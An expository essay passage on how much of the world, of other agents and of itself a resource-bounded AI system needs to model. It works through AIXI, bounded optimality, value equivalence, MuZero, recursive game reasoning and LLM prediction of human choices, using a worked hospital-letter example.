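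### AIXI, an agent outside its world

AIXI, the ideal agent that Karnofsky used for his more exact proposal, has none of these difficulties, but only because it isn't part of the world it models. It considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the best expected reward. Leaving out how it plans its later actions, the rule is

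choose the action that maximises the sum, over all programs q that fit the history so far, of 2^(−length of q) × (total future reward if q is the world)

AIXI gives a program 1,024 times as much weight as one that is ten bits longer. It can handle a world of any size because it considers every computable world at once. It also has unlimited time, so it finishes all its calculations before each action, however many there are.

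No computer can carry out this rule exactly, because it requires knowing what every program will output, including programs that run forever without producing anything, and the halting problem rules that out. Being incomputable also keeps AIXI from contradicting itself. It considers only computable worlds, so none of them contains AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, where nothing that happens in the game can overwrite how the player makes choices.

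*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if another agent in the world also runs AIXI, the true world is no longer among those the first AIXI considers. An agent can still predict well when the true world is not among its hypotheses. MIRI cites a result that AIXI's total prediction loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the initial weight AIXI gives that predictor. If that weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is at most 100 bits, however long the two run. But the known proofs that AIXI also acts well assume that the true world is among its hypotheses.

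Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct way of putting the agent into its own model. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its actions and observations by the same rules. They analyzed it theoretically in a very simple world that returns each action as the next observation. Ordinary AIXI learns to expect this echo, but joint AIXI can fail to become permanently confident of it for certain sequences of actions. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. A standard rescaling of its probabilities removes the failure in deterministic worlds. They think it is more promising to let an agent consider worlds that contain agents like itself, though this approach still assumes unlimited computing power.

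### What remains possible

The size and time arguments don't apply to partial models that are small and fast enough. Suppose a hospital program chooses which letter to send a patient based only on whether her last reading was high. The program needs only one bit of information about her, not the state of every cell in her body. It can also predict that it will send letter B after a high reading without simulating its other work.

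A partial model can still lead to a contradiction. If a system must announce one bit about what it will do and then does the opposite, the announcement will be wrong however little detail its model contains. But it can model everything that doesn't depend on the announcement.

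## How much of the world does a bounded system need to model?

A hospital program that keeps one bit of information about each patient is small enough to run but may still be bad. Judging it requires a standard that a real machine can meet. Perfect rationality, the classical standard, means taking the best possible action at every moment. No program meets this standard in a complicated setting, because working out the best action takes time.

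### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed comparing programs instead of actions. In one of their examples, a personal computer plays chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. It could find the best move by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but that might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it would lose on time. If the computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, it can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. That number is enormous but finite, so at least one of the programs has the best average result. Such a program is bounded-optimal:

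l* = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, that maximises V(l, M, E)

Here V is the expected score when M runs l in the set of environments E.

This standard makes the counterargument's second premise, that no real system has the resources for a full model of the world, much less relevant. None of the programs on the list contains a full model, so lacking one can't rank a program below the others. The comparison depends instead on which partial model, if any, the best program contains.

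More thorough reasoning can lower a system's average score when deadlines are unpredictable. Russell and Subramanian describe a mail-sorting machine that must read each address before the next envelope arrives. In their numerical example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish in time. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. The seven-second procedure finishes only three times in ten, so on its own it averages 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes half the time and averages 0.25. If the deadline always came after ten seconds, the seven-second procedure would be the best choice.

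The definition guarantees that a best program exists, but not that anyone can find it. It also keeps the agent outside its world, on a machine that nothing in the world can damage. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), removed that separation. In their measure of intelligence, a designer chooses only the agent's initial program, up to a fixed length. From then on the world's own laws run the program, and they may alter or destroy it. Its value is

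V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = sum over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time t, ρ gives the probability of that content under the world's laws, u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t.

The paper illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The agent is a square of cells containing a "heart" pattern, and it earns a point for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart. The most intelligent starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, whether it dodges gliders by reflex or by predicting them.

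Orseau and Ring score whole programs rather than requiring the agent to predict its own calculations. The highest-scoring program deals with self-reference only as far as doing so raises its score. This is a good answer to the claim that an intelligent system must have a full self-model. But we can't tell from it how much self-modelling would help in our world, because that depends on ρ, which nobody knows well enough to solve the equation.

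### When two models are interchangeable

A more practical result gives an exact condition for leaving something out. Planning programs often compare policies by their value, the total reward they can expect, with later rewards counting for less. They calculate it by repeating one step, the Bellman update:

new value of a state = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

The model of the world affects the update only through the two expectations. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of those policies and functions. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

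Suppose the hospital records each patient's last reading and whether she is worried, which makes four states. Letter A is mild and letter B is a stern warning. (The figures are invented, and the reading and the worry change independently of each other.)

| Last reading | Mood | Letter | Chance of a normal reading next | Chance of worry next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Calm | A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| High | Calm | B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
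| High | Worried | A | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| High | Worried | B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Normal | Calm | A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Normal | Calm | B | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Normal | Worried | A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Normal | Worried | B | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Suppose the program's only goal is normal readings. Calm and worried patients have the same chance of a normal reading, so the four states reduce to two, "high" and "normal", and four probabilities are enough. In both the two-state and four-state models, the best policy is to send B after a high reading and A after a normal one, and its value is the same. A model that treated worry as a coin toss would be value equivalent to the true model for this goal.

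A second goal gives a point for a normal reading next time and takes one away if the patient is then worried. After a high reading, letter A scores an average of 0.2 with a calm patient and −0.1 with a worried one, while letter B scores 0.3 and −0.3. The best letter now depends on the patient's mood. If half the patients with high readings are worried, a program that doesn't track mood does best by sending A to all of them, for an average of 0.05. A program that tracks all four states sends B to the calm patients and A to the worried ones, and averages 0.10.

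Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of models that pass, and that only the true model is left when all policies and value functions are included. With four states and two letters, a complete table of transition probabilities has 24 free numbers. Each independent value function fixes up to eight of them, so three functions can determine the whole table.

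A system that had to be right about every conceivable goal would thus need a full model, as the counterargument assumes. But general intelligence requires being right about many kinds of goals, which is far fewer than all of them. In a world with a million states, a thousand independent value functions would determine only about a tenth of a percent of the table. (A single goal can involve several such functions, since a planner evaluates many policies while searching for a good one.) A goal that combines old ones, such as one that counts worry as half a point instead of a whole one, requires no new probabilities.

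The resources needed to model people also depend on how details interact. Ten yes-or-no details about a patient give 1,024 states, and a complete table for two letters has about two million free numbers. If each detail changes independently of the others, forty numbers are enough. Estimates of the resources needed can therefore differ enormously, even when they include the same details.

Grimm and colleagues tested whether value equivalence helps when a model has to be small. They recorded random behaviour in simple tasks, such as moving through four rooms, and fitted models of limited size to this data. They fitted some models in the usual way, to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and others to give the right Bellman updates. Plans made with the second kind earned more reward, especially under the tightest limits. A small model fitted for accuracy may use its capacity on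 things that don't affect the reward. For example, a model with room for only two states might distinguish calm patients from worried ones but not high blood pressure from low.

### MuZero and its successors

The best-known demonstration is MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2020. Its predecessor AlphaZero had the rules of each game built in, whereas MuZero learns what it needs from play. *OptionZero* (2025), which builds on it, describes the three neural networks involved. To choose a move, MuZero does the following:

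1. A representation network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and the reward.
3. A prediction network estimates how good each hidden state is and which moves look promising there.
4. A tree search uses these networks to explore many imagined continuations, and MuZero plays a move that the search favours.

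MuZero's networks are trained to predict rewards, values and good moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises that the hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a standard collection of Atari games.

MuZero shows that a planner can reach superhuman strength with a model that omits whatever doesn't bear on winning. But DeepMind trained a separate MuZero for each game, with one measure of success, and omitting information does the least harm under those conditions. If someone asked the chess version to keep its bishops even when that meant losing, its hidden state might lack the information it needed. MuZero is therefore at least as much evidence about narrow optimisers as about general ones.

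Researchers have since extended MuZero's design while keeping its principle. One extension matters for predicting people, because MuZero's dynamics network returns a single next state for each move, but a patient may react to the same letter in several ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this version, from 2022, which inserts a chance step between the action and its result. Another extension, OptionZero, learns sequences of actions that its search can treat as one step, so it can look further ahead. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still presents MuZero as its example of a world model built for planning.

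### The information in an optimal policy

Value equivalence identifies what a model may omit. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about its world. Suppose an observer knows only that the world has n states and m possible actions in each, and regards all sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world.

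The proof counts policies, each of which assigns an action to every state. With m actions and n states, there are mⁿ policies. Swapping the labels of two actions in one state turns a world where one policy is best into an equally likely world where another is best, so every policy is equally likely to be best. Ties have probability zero, so learning the best policy narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ.

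For the hospital's four states and two letters, this comes to four bits, while writing out the complete table to two decimals would take about 140 bits. With 1,000 states and two actions, the policy carries 1,000 bits, and the table has nearly two million free numbers. The policy's bit count is the same for short-term and long-term goals, and for any reward that depends on the state, as long as some states earn more than others. The theorem that general agents contain world models recovers every transition probability because it assumes competence at a large set of goals, and competence at a single goal reveals far less.

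Harwood and colleagues assume that the agent sees the true state, has no memory, never acts at random and is optimal. They also assume that all worlds are equally likely, which matters most here because it rules out the regularities that make small models possible. An observer who already knew that worry doesn't affect blood pressure would learn only two bits from the best policy for normal readings, because calm and worried patients get the same letters. The result also concerns only the information a policy contains, not what it takes to find one. A list of four letters holds all four bits, but the hospital can't write the right list without trying both letters on many patients.

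### A model that is always too small

These results describe a fixed world and a finished model. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers, argue that real agents are never in that position. According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent can't learn a final solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one. Javed concluded in a 2023 talk, summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed*, that the most promising methods for such a world learn continually and use little computation.

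A larger computer may not change this. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. The thesis contrasts the hypothesis with a rival one, that ever larger networks converge on the same representation of reality. Both can be partly right. Networks might converge on the same representation of how blood pressure works and still have to track how a particular town's patients feel this month.

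The hypothesis is informal, and earlier attempts to make it exact gave the agent an arbitrary size limit. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive the limit from the agent being part of its world, much as Demski and Garrabrant argued that an agent can't hold a complete model of itself. Their world, like the Game of Life, is an unbounded computation that can run any program and whose rules act locally. An agent is a finite patch of this world with inputs, outputs and an internal state. However large the patch is, the world it interacts with has infinitely many possible states, and the agent sees only part of it.

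They then define interactivity, a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Interactivity is close to zero for an agent that always does the same thing, because its future is simple, and for one that acts by coin toss, because its past doesn't help predict its future. High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible interactivity depends on the agent's capacity, so more capacity always allows more interactivity.

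No program can calculate K in general, so in practice the paper uses prediction error instead. It compares two copies of the agent's predictor, one frozen and one still learning, and scores the agent by how much smaller the learning copy's errors are. The paper proves that an agent maximising this score does worse if it stops learning. This is true almost by definition, because the score is zero whenever the two copies are the same. The proof doesn't show that a hospital program whose goal is normal readings must keep learning.

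The experiment uses an agent that observes only its own actions. A linear predictor forecasts those actions, and a deep network chooses them to keep the score high. With a purely linear network, the agent sustained its score by producing waves that slowly changed shape, so the predictor always had something new to learn. With the usual nonlinear units (ReLUs), the score collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot. Extra depth doesn't let a linear network represent anything new, but it can let the network change its behaviour faster. The linear predictor may have favoured linear behaviour. The experiment also tests whether an agent can keep learning, so it provides little evidence about how large a model of the outside world should be.

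The hospital example gives a better reason for continual revision. Suppose the program pursues the second goal with the two-state model, which omits worry, and the proportion of patients with high readings who are worried changes over time. The table shows the average score after a high reading.

| Share worried | Two states, fitted once at 20 percent | Two states, refitted | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|
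| 20 percent | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 50 percent | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 80 percent | −0.18 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

The laws of this small world never change, so the four-state model never needs refitting. But for a program that can't represent worry, the omitted detail shows up as drift, with letter B working well one year and badly the next. The program recovers much of the loss by refitting its averages, which makes it switch from B to A when more than a third of the patients are worried. A bounded agent whose model is always too small can expect this kind of drift everywhere, so it needs resources for regular revision as well as for the model itself.

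### Which details of a reader, and of oneself, are worth keeping?

The value of a detail about a reader is the score a program gets with it minus the best score it can get without it. In the table, knowing whether a patient is worried adds 0.04 points per high reading when 20 percent are worried, 0.05 at 50 percent and 0.02 at 80 percent. The gain peaks at about 0.07 when a third are worried, because the two letters then do equally well on average and a program without the detail has no basis for choosing between them. If finding out a patient's mood lowers the score by 0.06 points, a bounded-optimal program does so only when between 30 and 40 percent are worried.

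Most facts about a reader fall far below that threshold, but a rare detail can still be worth keeping. If letter B makes one patient in a thousand abandon all treatment, at a loss of 100 points, then recognising that patient is worth up to 0.1 points per patient, which is more than knowing everyone's mood is worth. A model fitted for overall accuracy would probably omit such a rare detail.

A general assistant can't settle in advance which details about a person matter. A patient's knowledge of the law, for example, is relevant when she asks about her lease but not when she asks about her tablets. The assistant can often ask her for a detail instead of storing or predicting it, and to do that it only needs to know which details would affect its advice.

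It still takes work to find out which details are safe to omit. The hospital can't establish that worry has no effect on blood pressure without measuring both. MuZero learns which details matter during training, over a very large number of games. A small model may therefore take little computation to run but a lot of data or training to find. A system that has dropped a detail may also fail to detect when that detail starts to matter.

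The same test applies to a system's own future outputs. If the hospital program has to decide today whether to book a nurse for patients who will get letter B next month, it needs only one bit about its future output, because the letter's wording can't change the booking. To order the right envelopes, it would need only the letter's length.

MuZero has a partial self-model in this sense. At each imagined position, its prediction network estimates which moves the program's own search would favour, and training brings these estimates closer to the search's results. One pass through the network replaces an entire search, so the program avoids the endless regress of simulating itself, though the estimates are sometimes wrong. The program also uses them to choose which continuations to examine first. Here a rough self-model saves more computation than it uses, a possibility missing from the counterargument.

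The resources needed to model what patients expect the program to do are harder to estimate than those needed to model their mood. If patients learn that worried people get the milder letter, some calm patients will claim to be worried, and the probabilities in the hospital's table will change because the program acted on the table.

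## What does it cost to predict people who are predicting the system?

The hospital program can do worse by asking about mood than by not asking, because calm patients may say they are worried so that they get the milder letter A. When 20 percent of the patients with high readings are worried, the program scores 0.22 points per patient if everyone answers honestly, and 0.18 if it sends everyone the stern letter B without asking. If all the calm patients lie, everyone gets letter A and the score drops to 0.14.

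The program's designers could anticipate this and make it ignore the claims. Patients could anticipate that too, and see that a false claim would gain them nothing. If lying takes any effort, they would then tell the truth, and the program would do better to rely on their claims again. That is where the reasoning started, so more steps would only repeat the cycle. The program's best policy depends on what patients expect it to do, which depends on what they think it predicts they will do.

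In this example, the program can avoid the regress by counting claims. Trusting the claims is better as long as fewer than half of the calm patients lie, which means fewer than 60 percent of all patients report worry. A program that knows the true share of worried patients only has to compare the share who report worry with that threshold. But it can't count claims until patients have reacted, so a system that has to be right the first time must work through at least some of the steps.

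### How fast the work grows

The amount of work depends on how much the system can reuse. Suppose the program considers ten possible models of a patient, each of which contains ten possible models of the program, and so on. The fourth level has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 models, and a fifth would have 100,000.

Now suppose two players face the same ten options and the same payoffs, and each level consists of a single prediction. To find the best reply to a prediction, a player checks each of its ten options against each of the other player's ten, which takes 100 evaluations. Because the game is symmetric, that reply also predicts what the other player would do at that level, so the next level can start from it. Four levels take 400 evaluations, and a fifth adds only 100.

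Reuse is harder when people know different things. A patient who has had three stern letters may have a different idea of the program from one who has had none, so the same calculation no longer works for both. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) describes this situation with interactive POMDPs, in which an agent assigns probabilities both to the hidden states of the world and to models of the other agent. Such a model can cover the other agent's abilities, preferences and beliefs, including its beliefs about the first agent.

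An interactive POMDP is at least as hard as an ordinary one, because an ordinary POMDP is the special case with only one agent. Finding the best plan of limited length in an ordinary POMDP is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve such problems with a moderate amount of memory, but all known methods may take exponential time. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi considered approximation crucial for getting beyond toy problems.

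One approximation, from Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), keeps a random sample of possible situations. Each situation includes a model of the other agent, which has its own random sample, and so on down the levels. This reduces the work of tracking beliefs but not the number of plans to compare. Another method considers only selected beliefs, but according to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the dimension of these beliefs grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

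Planning can be this hard even if nobody lies or competes. Suppose one hospital program chooses letters and another assigns nurses, and both serve the same goal. Every day, each program takes one of two actions and then receives a yes-or-no signal that the other can't see. They can't communicate, so their designers must give each program a rule for every sequence of signals it might receive.

| Days | Situations needing a rule, per program | Plans for one program | Pairs of plans |
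|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | About 1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | About 2 billion | About 5 × 10¹⁸ |

This problem is called decentralised control. Bernstein and colleagues (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that it is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Such problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm that solves every case, whereas PPAD-hard problems are only widely believed to have none.

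These results are about finding the best possible plans in the worst cases. If the two programs could share their signals every evening, they could plan as a single agent. Even without sharing, a simple pair of rules might do nearly as well as the best pair. The theorems therefore support the counterargument's claim that full models of other agents require too much computation, but they don't establish how much a useful partial model requires.

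### Why a few levels can be enough

In a well-known game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Economists describe players by how many steps they reason. By the usual convention, a level-0 player guesses 50 and a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) follows the same convention. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33, and a level-2 player expects 33 and guesses 22. If everyone reasons without limit, they all guess 0, which is the only equilibrium.

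Real people stop much earlier. In experiments Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first-round guesses averaged about 37, so the winning number was about 25.

| Level | Guess | Distance from 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 33 | 8 |
| 2 | 22 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 25 |

A player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would have missed by as much as one who didn't reason at all. The best reply is to reason one level deeper than the other players, and anyone who goes further overestimates how deeply they reason. Stopping early also avoids having to find an equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard in general games. But guesses fall as people play more rounds, so the right level can change and a system has to keep estimating it.

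People can also misjudge how deeply a machine reasons. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played a three-player version of the game against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. As the title indicates, people expected rational opponents, but both models had guessed 50. If the closest guess wins, overestimating the models does no harm, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50.

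When only two players try to guess two thirds of the average of their guesses, the lower guess always wins because the target is closer to it. A player can therefore guess 0 without predicting the other's guess. How much modelling a system needs depends on the situation as well as on the people in it.

### Predictions that are right on both sides

Level-k reasoning is flawed because each player assumes that the other stops one step earlier. Two level-2 players, for example, both expect a guess of 33 and both see a guess of 22. This assumption may be acceptable when a system faces people it has studied, but it is less satisfactory as a theory of two capable agents, because at least one of them will always be wrong about the other.

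Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 how players' predictions of each other can become correct. Their players start with probabilities for the strategies the others might follow, update them after every round, and always play the best reply to their current beliefs. Their predictions become accurate if each player gives some positive probability, however small, to what the others really do, a condition known as a "grain of truth". In repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, play then approaches a Nash equilibrium.

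The condition is hard to satisfy. Player 1's list of possible strategies for player 2 may leave out player 2's best reply to its own beliefs. Adding that reply changes player 1's beliefs and therefore player 1's best reply, which may now be missing from player 2's list. Adding that one changes player 2's best reply again. The players need a collection of strategies that already contains the best replies of players who reason about the whole collection.

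Researchers found such a collection using reflective oracles. An oracle here is an imaginary device that programs can consult, not an AI system. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", and M may itself consult the oracle. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction described earlier by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. Suppose M queries whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time, so M outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong.

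*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses these oracles to let agents consider every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate. Such a program can also compute the best policy for an agent with beliefs about all these environments, so the collection includes environments containing such agents. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that such an agent keeps a grain of truth even if its environment contains equally powerful agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives improved proofs and uses the same method to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

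Wolpert's theorem that two devices can't infer each other still holds. It concerns devices that always give the correct yes-or-no answer, while these agents only have probabilities that become accurate with experience.

### Beliefs about whole universes

The 2016 agents still treat their own policy as separate from the environment, much as AIXI does. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their agents assign probabilities to "universes". A universe is a rule that generates the whole history, including the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The agent's prediction is a weighted average over universes:

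ρ(next event | history) = sum over universes λ of w(λ | history) × λ(next event | history)

Here w is the probability the agent currently gives to universe λ. ρ is a self-model when the next event is one of the agent's own actions, and an environment model when the next event is an observation that follows a given action. The environment model covers the effects of the agent's outputs and, if the universe contains people, their reactions. The agent acts, updates w based on that action, observes the result, and updates w again.

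An agent that can plan without limit doesn't need the self-model to choose an action, because it compares all possible future policies using the environment model alone. Meulemans and colleagues also describe an agent that needs less computation. It compares only its immediate options and uses the self-model to predict what it will do afterwards, similar to how MuZero uses rough predictions of its own search. But for any fixed number of planning steps, the researchers construct a case in which this agent never learns to act as well as the unlimited planner. Agents that plan further ahead and more accurately over time don't have this problem.

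Because the agent's own actions change w, they can change its predictions about others. Suppose two identical agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, in which both get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. They care only about the current round. Each starts with a 10 percent probability that the other is its copy. Otherwise, it expects the other to be an unrelated agent that, after any run of defections, has an even chance of cooperating next. (These figures are invented, but the calculation follows the paper.)

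| Mutual defections so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

A copy always matches the agent's move, while an unrelated agent would have matched each defection only half the time, so every match doubles the odds that the other agent is a copy. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected score once the probability that the other is a copy exceeds one half. Both agents reach this point after four rounds and cooperate from then on.

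This result depends on a disputed view of rational choice. The agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate, although the decision has no effect on the other. Causal decision theorists would object that defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does. The paper uses this evidential reasoning because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities, and because it opens new ways to cooperate. The cooperation is therefore partly built in. It also depends on the initial probabilities, because agents that give too little weight to being copies of each other defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a substantial weight because a universe with two identical agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents.

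Their equilibrium results have the same structure as Kalai and Lehrer's. If the agents have a grain of truth, they approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that happens. In a repeated game with visible moves, agents that see no connection between their choices and others' choices approach a Nash equilibrium, as before.

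When agents see only part of the world and have to learn what is rewarded, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The researchers prove that any combination of deterministic policies can then be a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, a hospital program might predict with certainty that patients would abandon treatment if it sent letter B. It would then always send letter A, correctly predict the results, and never get evidence that its prediction about letter B was wrong. Agents' predictions about each other can be entirely consistent and still leave everyone worse off, unless the agents sometimes test their beliefs about actions they don't normally take.

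None of this gives an algorithm that a real computer could run in full. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but in general nobody can tell whether they have settled yet. Meulemans and colleagues introduce an alternative, and prove that it exists, called the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. It allows only a limited number of questions per action, so agents that use it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. These agents must also all start from the same initial probabilities.

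The paper's practical suggestion is to train a neural network on records of agents that predict one another. The network returns its prediction after a fixed amount of computation, however many levels of reasoning shaped the recorded behaviour, because it doesn't simulate them one by one. If its prediction is poor, the system can use extra computation to reason through a few levels explicitly. This can make better use of what the network has learned, but it adds no new information about the other party. Most of the work of handling the regress thus moves into training and data, and the trained network isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

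A self-model can also make others easier to predict. Two AI agents built on the same underlying model will often behave alike, so each can use predictions of its own behavior to predict the other's, even in situations neither has faced before. This helps much less with people, who aren't copies of the system.

### Programs that play against people

Recent game-playing programs show that some contests require little nested modelling. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of their pieces. Ataraxos uses one network to sample what the hidden pieces might be, then plays each candidate move forward for a limited number of turns. In these simulated turns, the opponent always plays as Ataraxos itself would, whoever the real opponent is. The program uses a model of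 its own play in place of a model of a human, with no further level of nesting.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports how much computing a similarly direct approach took. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The researchers trained a network by having it play against itself, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a public two-player ladder and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The network may well have learned to anticipate opponents, but the researchers didn't have to build a hierarchy of beliefs into it.

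This works because one player's gain in these games is the other's loss. In a two-player game of this kind, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, so a program that gets close to one doesn't have to know whom it is facing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't lose on average, even to someone who knows the strategy. But that player can't take advantage of someone who always plays rock either, because doing so requires a model of the opponent.

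The guarantee disappears when there are more players or when their interests partly coincide. Meulemans and colleagues note that the most impressive results with several learning agents come from pure competition or pure cooperation, and they consider the mixed case unsolved. One mixed case is Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Meta's program Cicero reached human level in 2022. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Cicero combined planning algorithms with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, but it needed extensive training on records of human play. A later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues attributed its success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication, so Cicero is weaker evidence about predicting people in conversation than its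 results suggest.

*DipLLM* (2025) partly avoids the human element of Diplomacy. It compares a fine-tuned language model with Cicero in a version without messages, where one program plays against six copies of another. To save time, the main comparison leaves out Cicero's search for an equilibrium before each move. Cicero still scored 20.8 percent against a range of programs, while seven equally strong players would average 14.3 percent. Part of its skill therefore came from its trained network, without working through the other players' reasoning at every turn.

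The agency that rates a bank faces a problem more like Diplomacy than Stratego. Depositors aren't trying to make its forecasts fail, and the agency can't learn how they behave by playing against itself. It could calculate what perfectly rational depositors would do, but as in the guessing game, that may predict real depositors poorly. It needs evidence about people to find out whether they would start withdrawing their money at a published risk of 0.3 or only at 0.6.

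## How well do current AI systems predict people's reactions?

The rating agency could ask a large language model at what published risk depositors would start withdrawing their money. Such models learn to continue text written by people, which contains a lot of information about what people think and do. Whether the agency should trust the answer depends on how well these models predict real people.

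### Choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues presented a model called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain English, covering about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on the choices of 90 percent of the participants. For the remaining 10 percent, Centaur had to predict each choice from what the person had seen and done so far.

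On average, Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability of 64 percent. Llama without the extra training gave them 56 percent, and specialised models that psychologists had developed for particular experiments gave them 57 percent. (These are geometric means, calculated from the published log-likelihoods.) Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one experiment. In a gambling task with three options, it gave the actual choices a probability of 66 percent, compared with 38 percent for a specialised model, even though Centaur's training data contained no three-option tasks.

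But predicting the next choice is easier than predicting a reaction. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one of two options pays off more often until, halfway through, the odds reverse without warning. Suppose a player chooses the first option 53 times and then the second 47 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule plays the task by itself, it picks the same option every time, even after the odds reverse.

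Namazova and colleagues found a similar gap in Centaur. It predicted the next choice in this task better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less to the reversal, and in some runs not at all. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people. In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people in that task, so similar total scores can come from different behaviour.

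This criticism matters to the hospital. A program with a record that a patient has taken her tablets for thirty days can safely predict that she will take them tomorrow. But to choose between two letters, it has to predict what she would do in the weeks after receiving a letter that nobody has sent yet.

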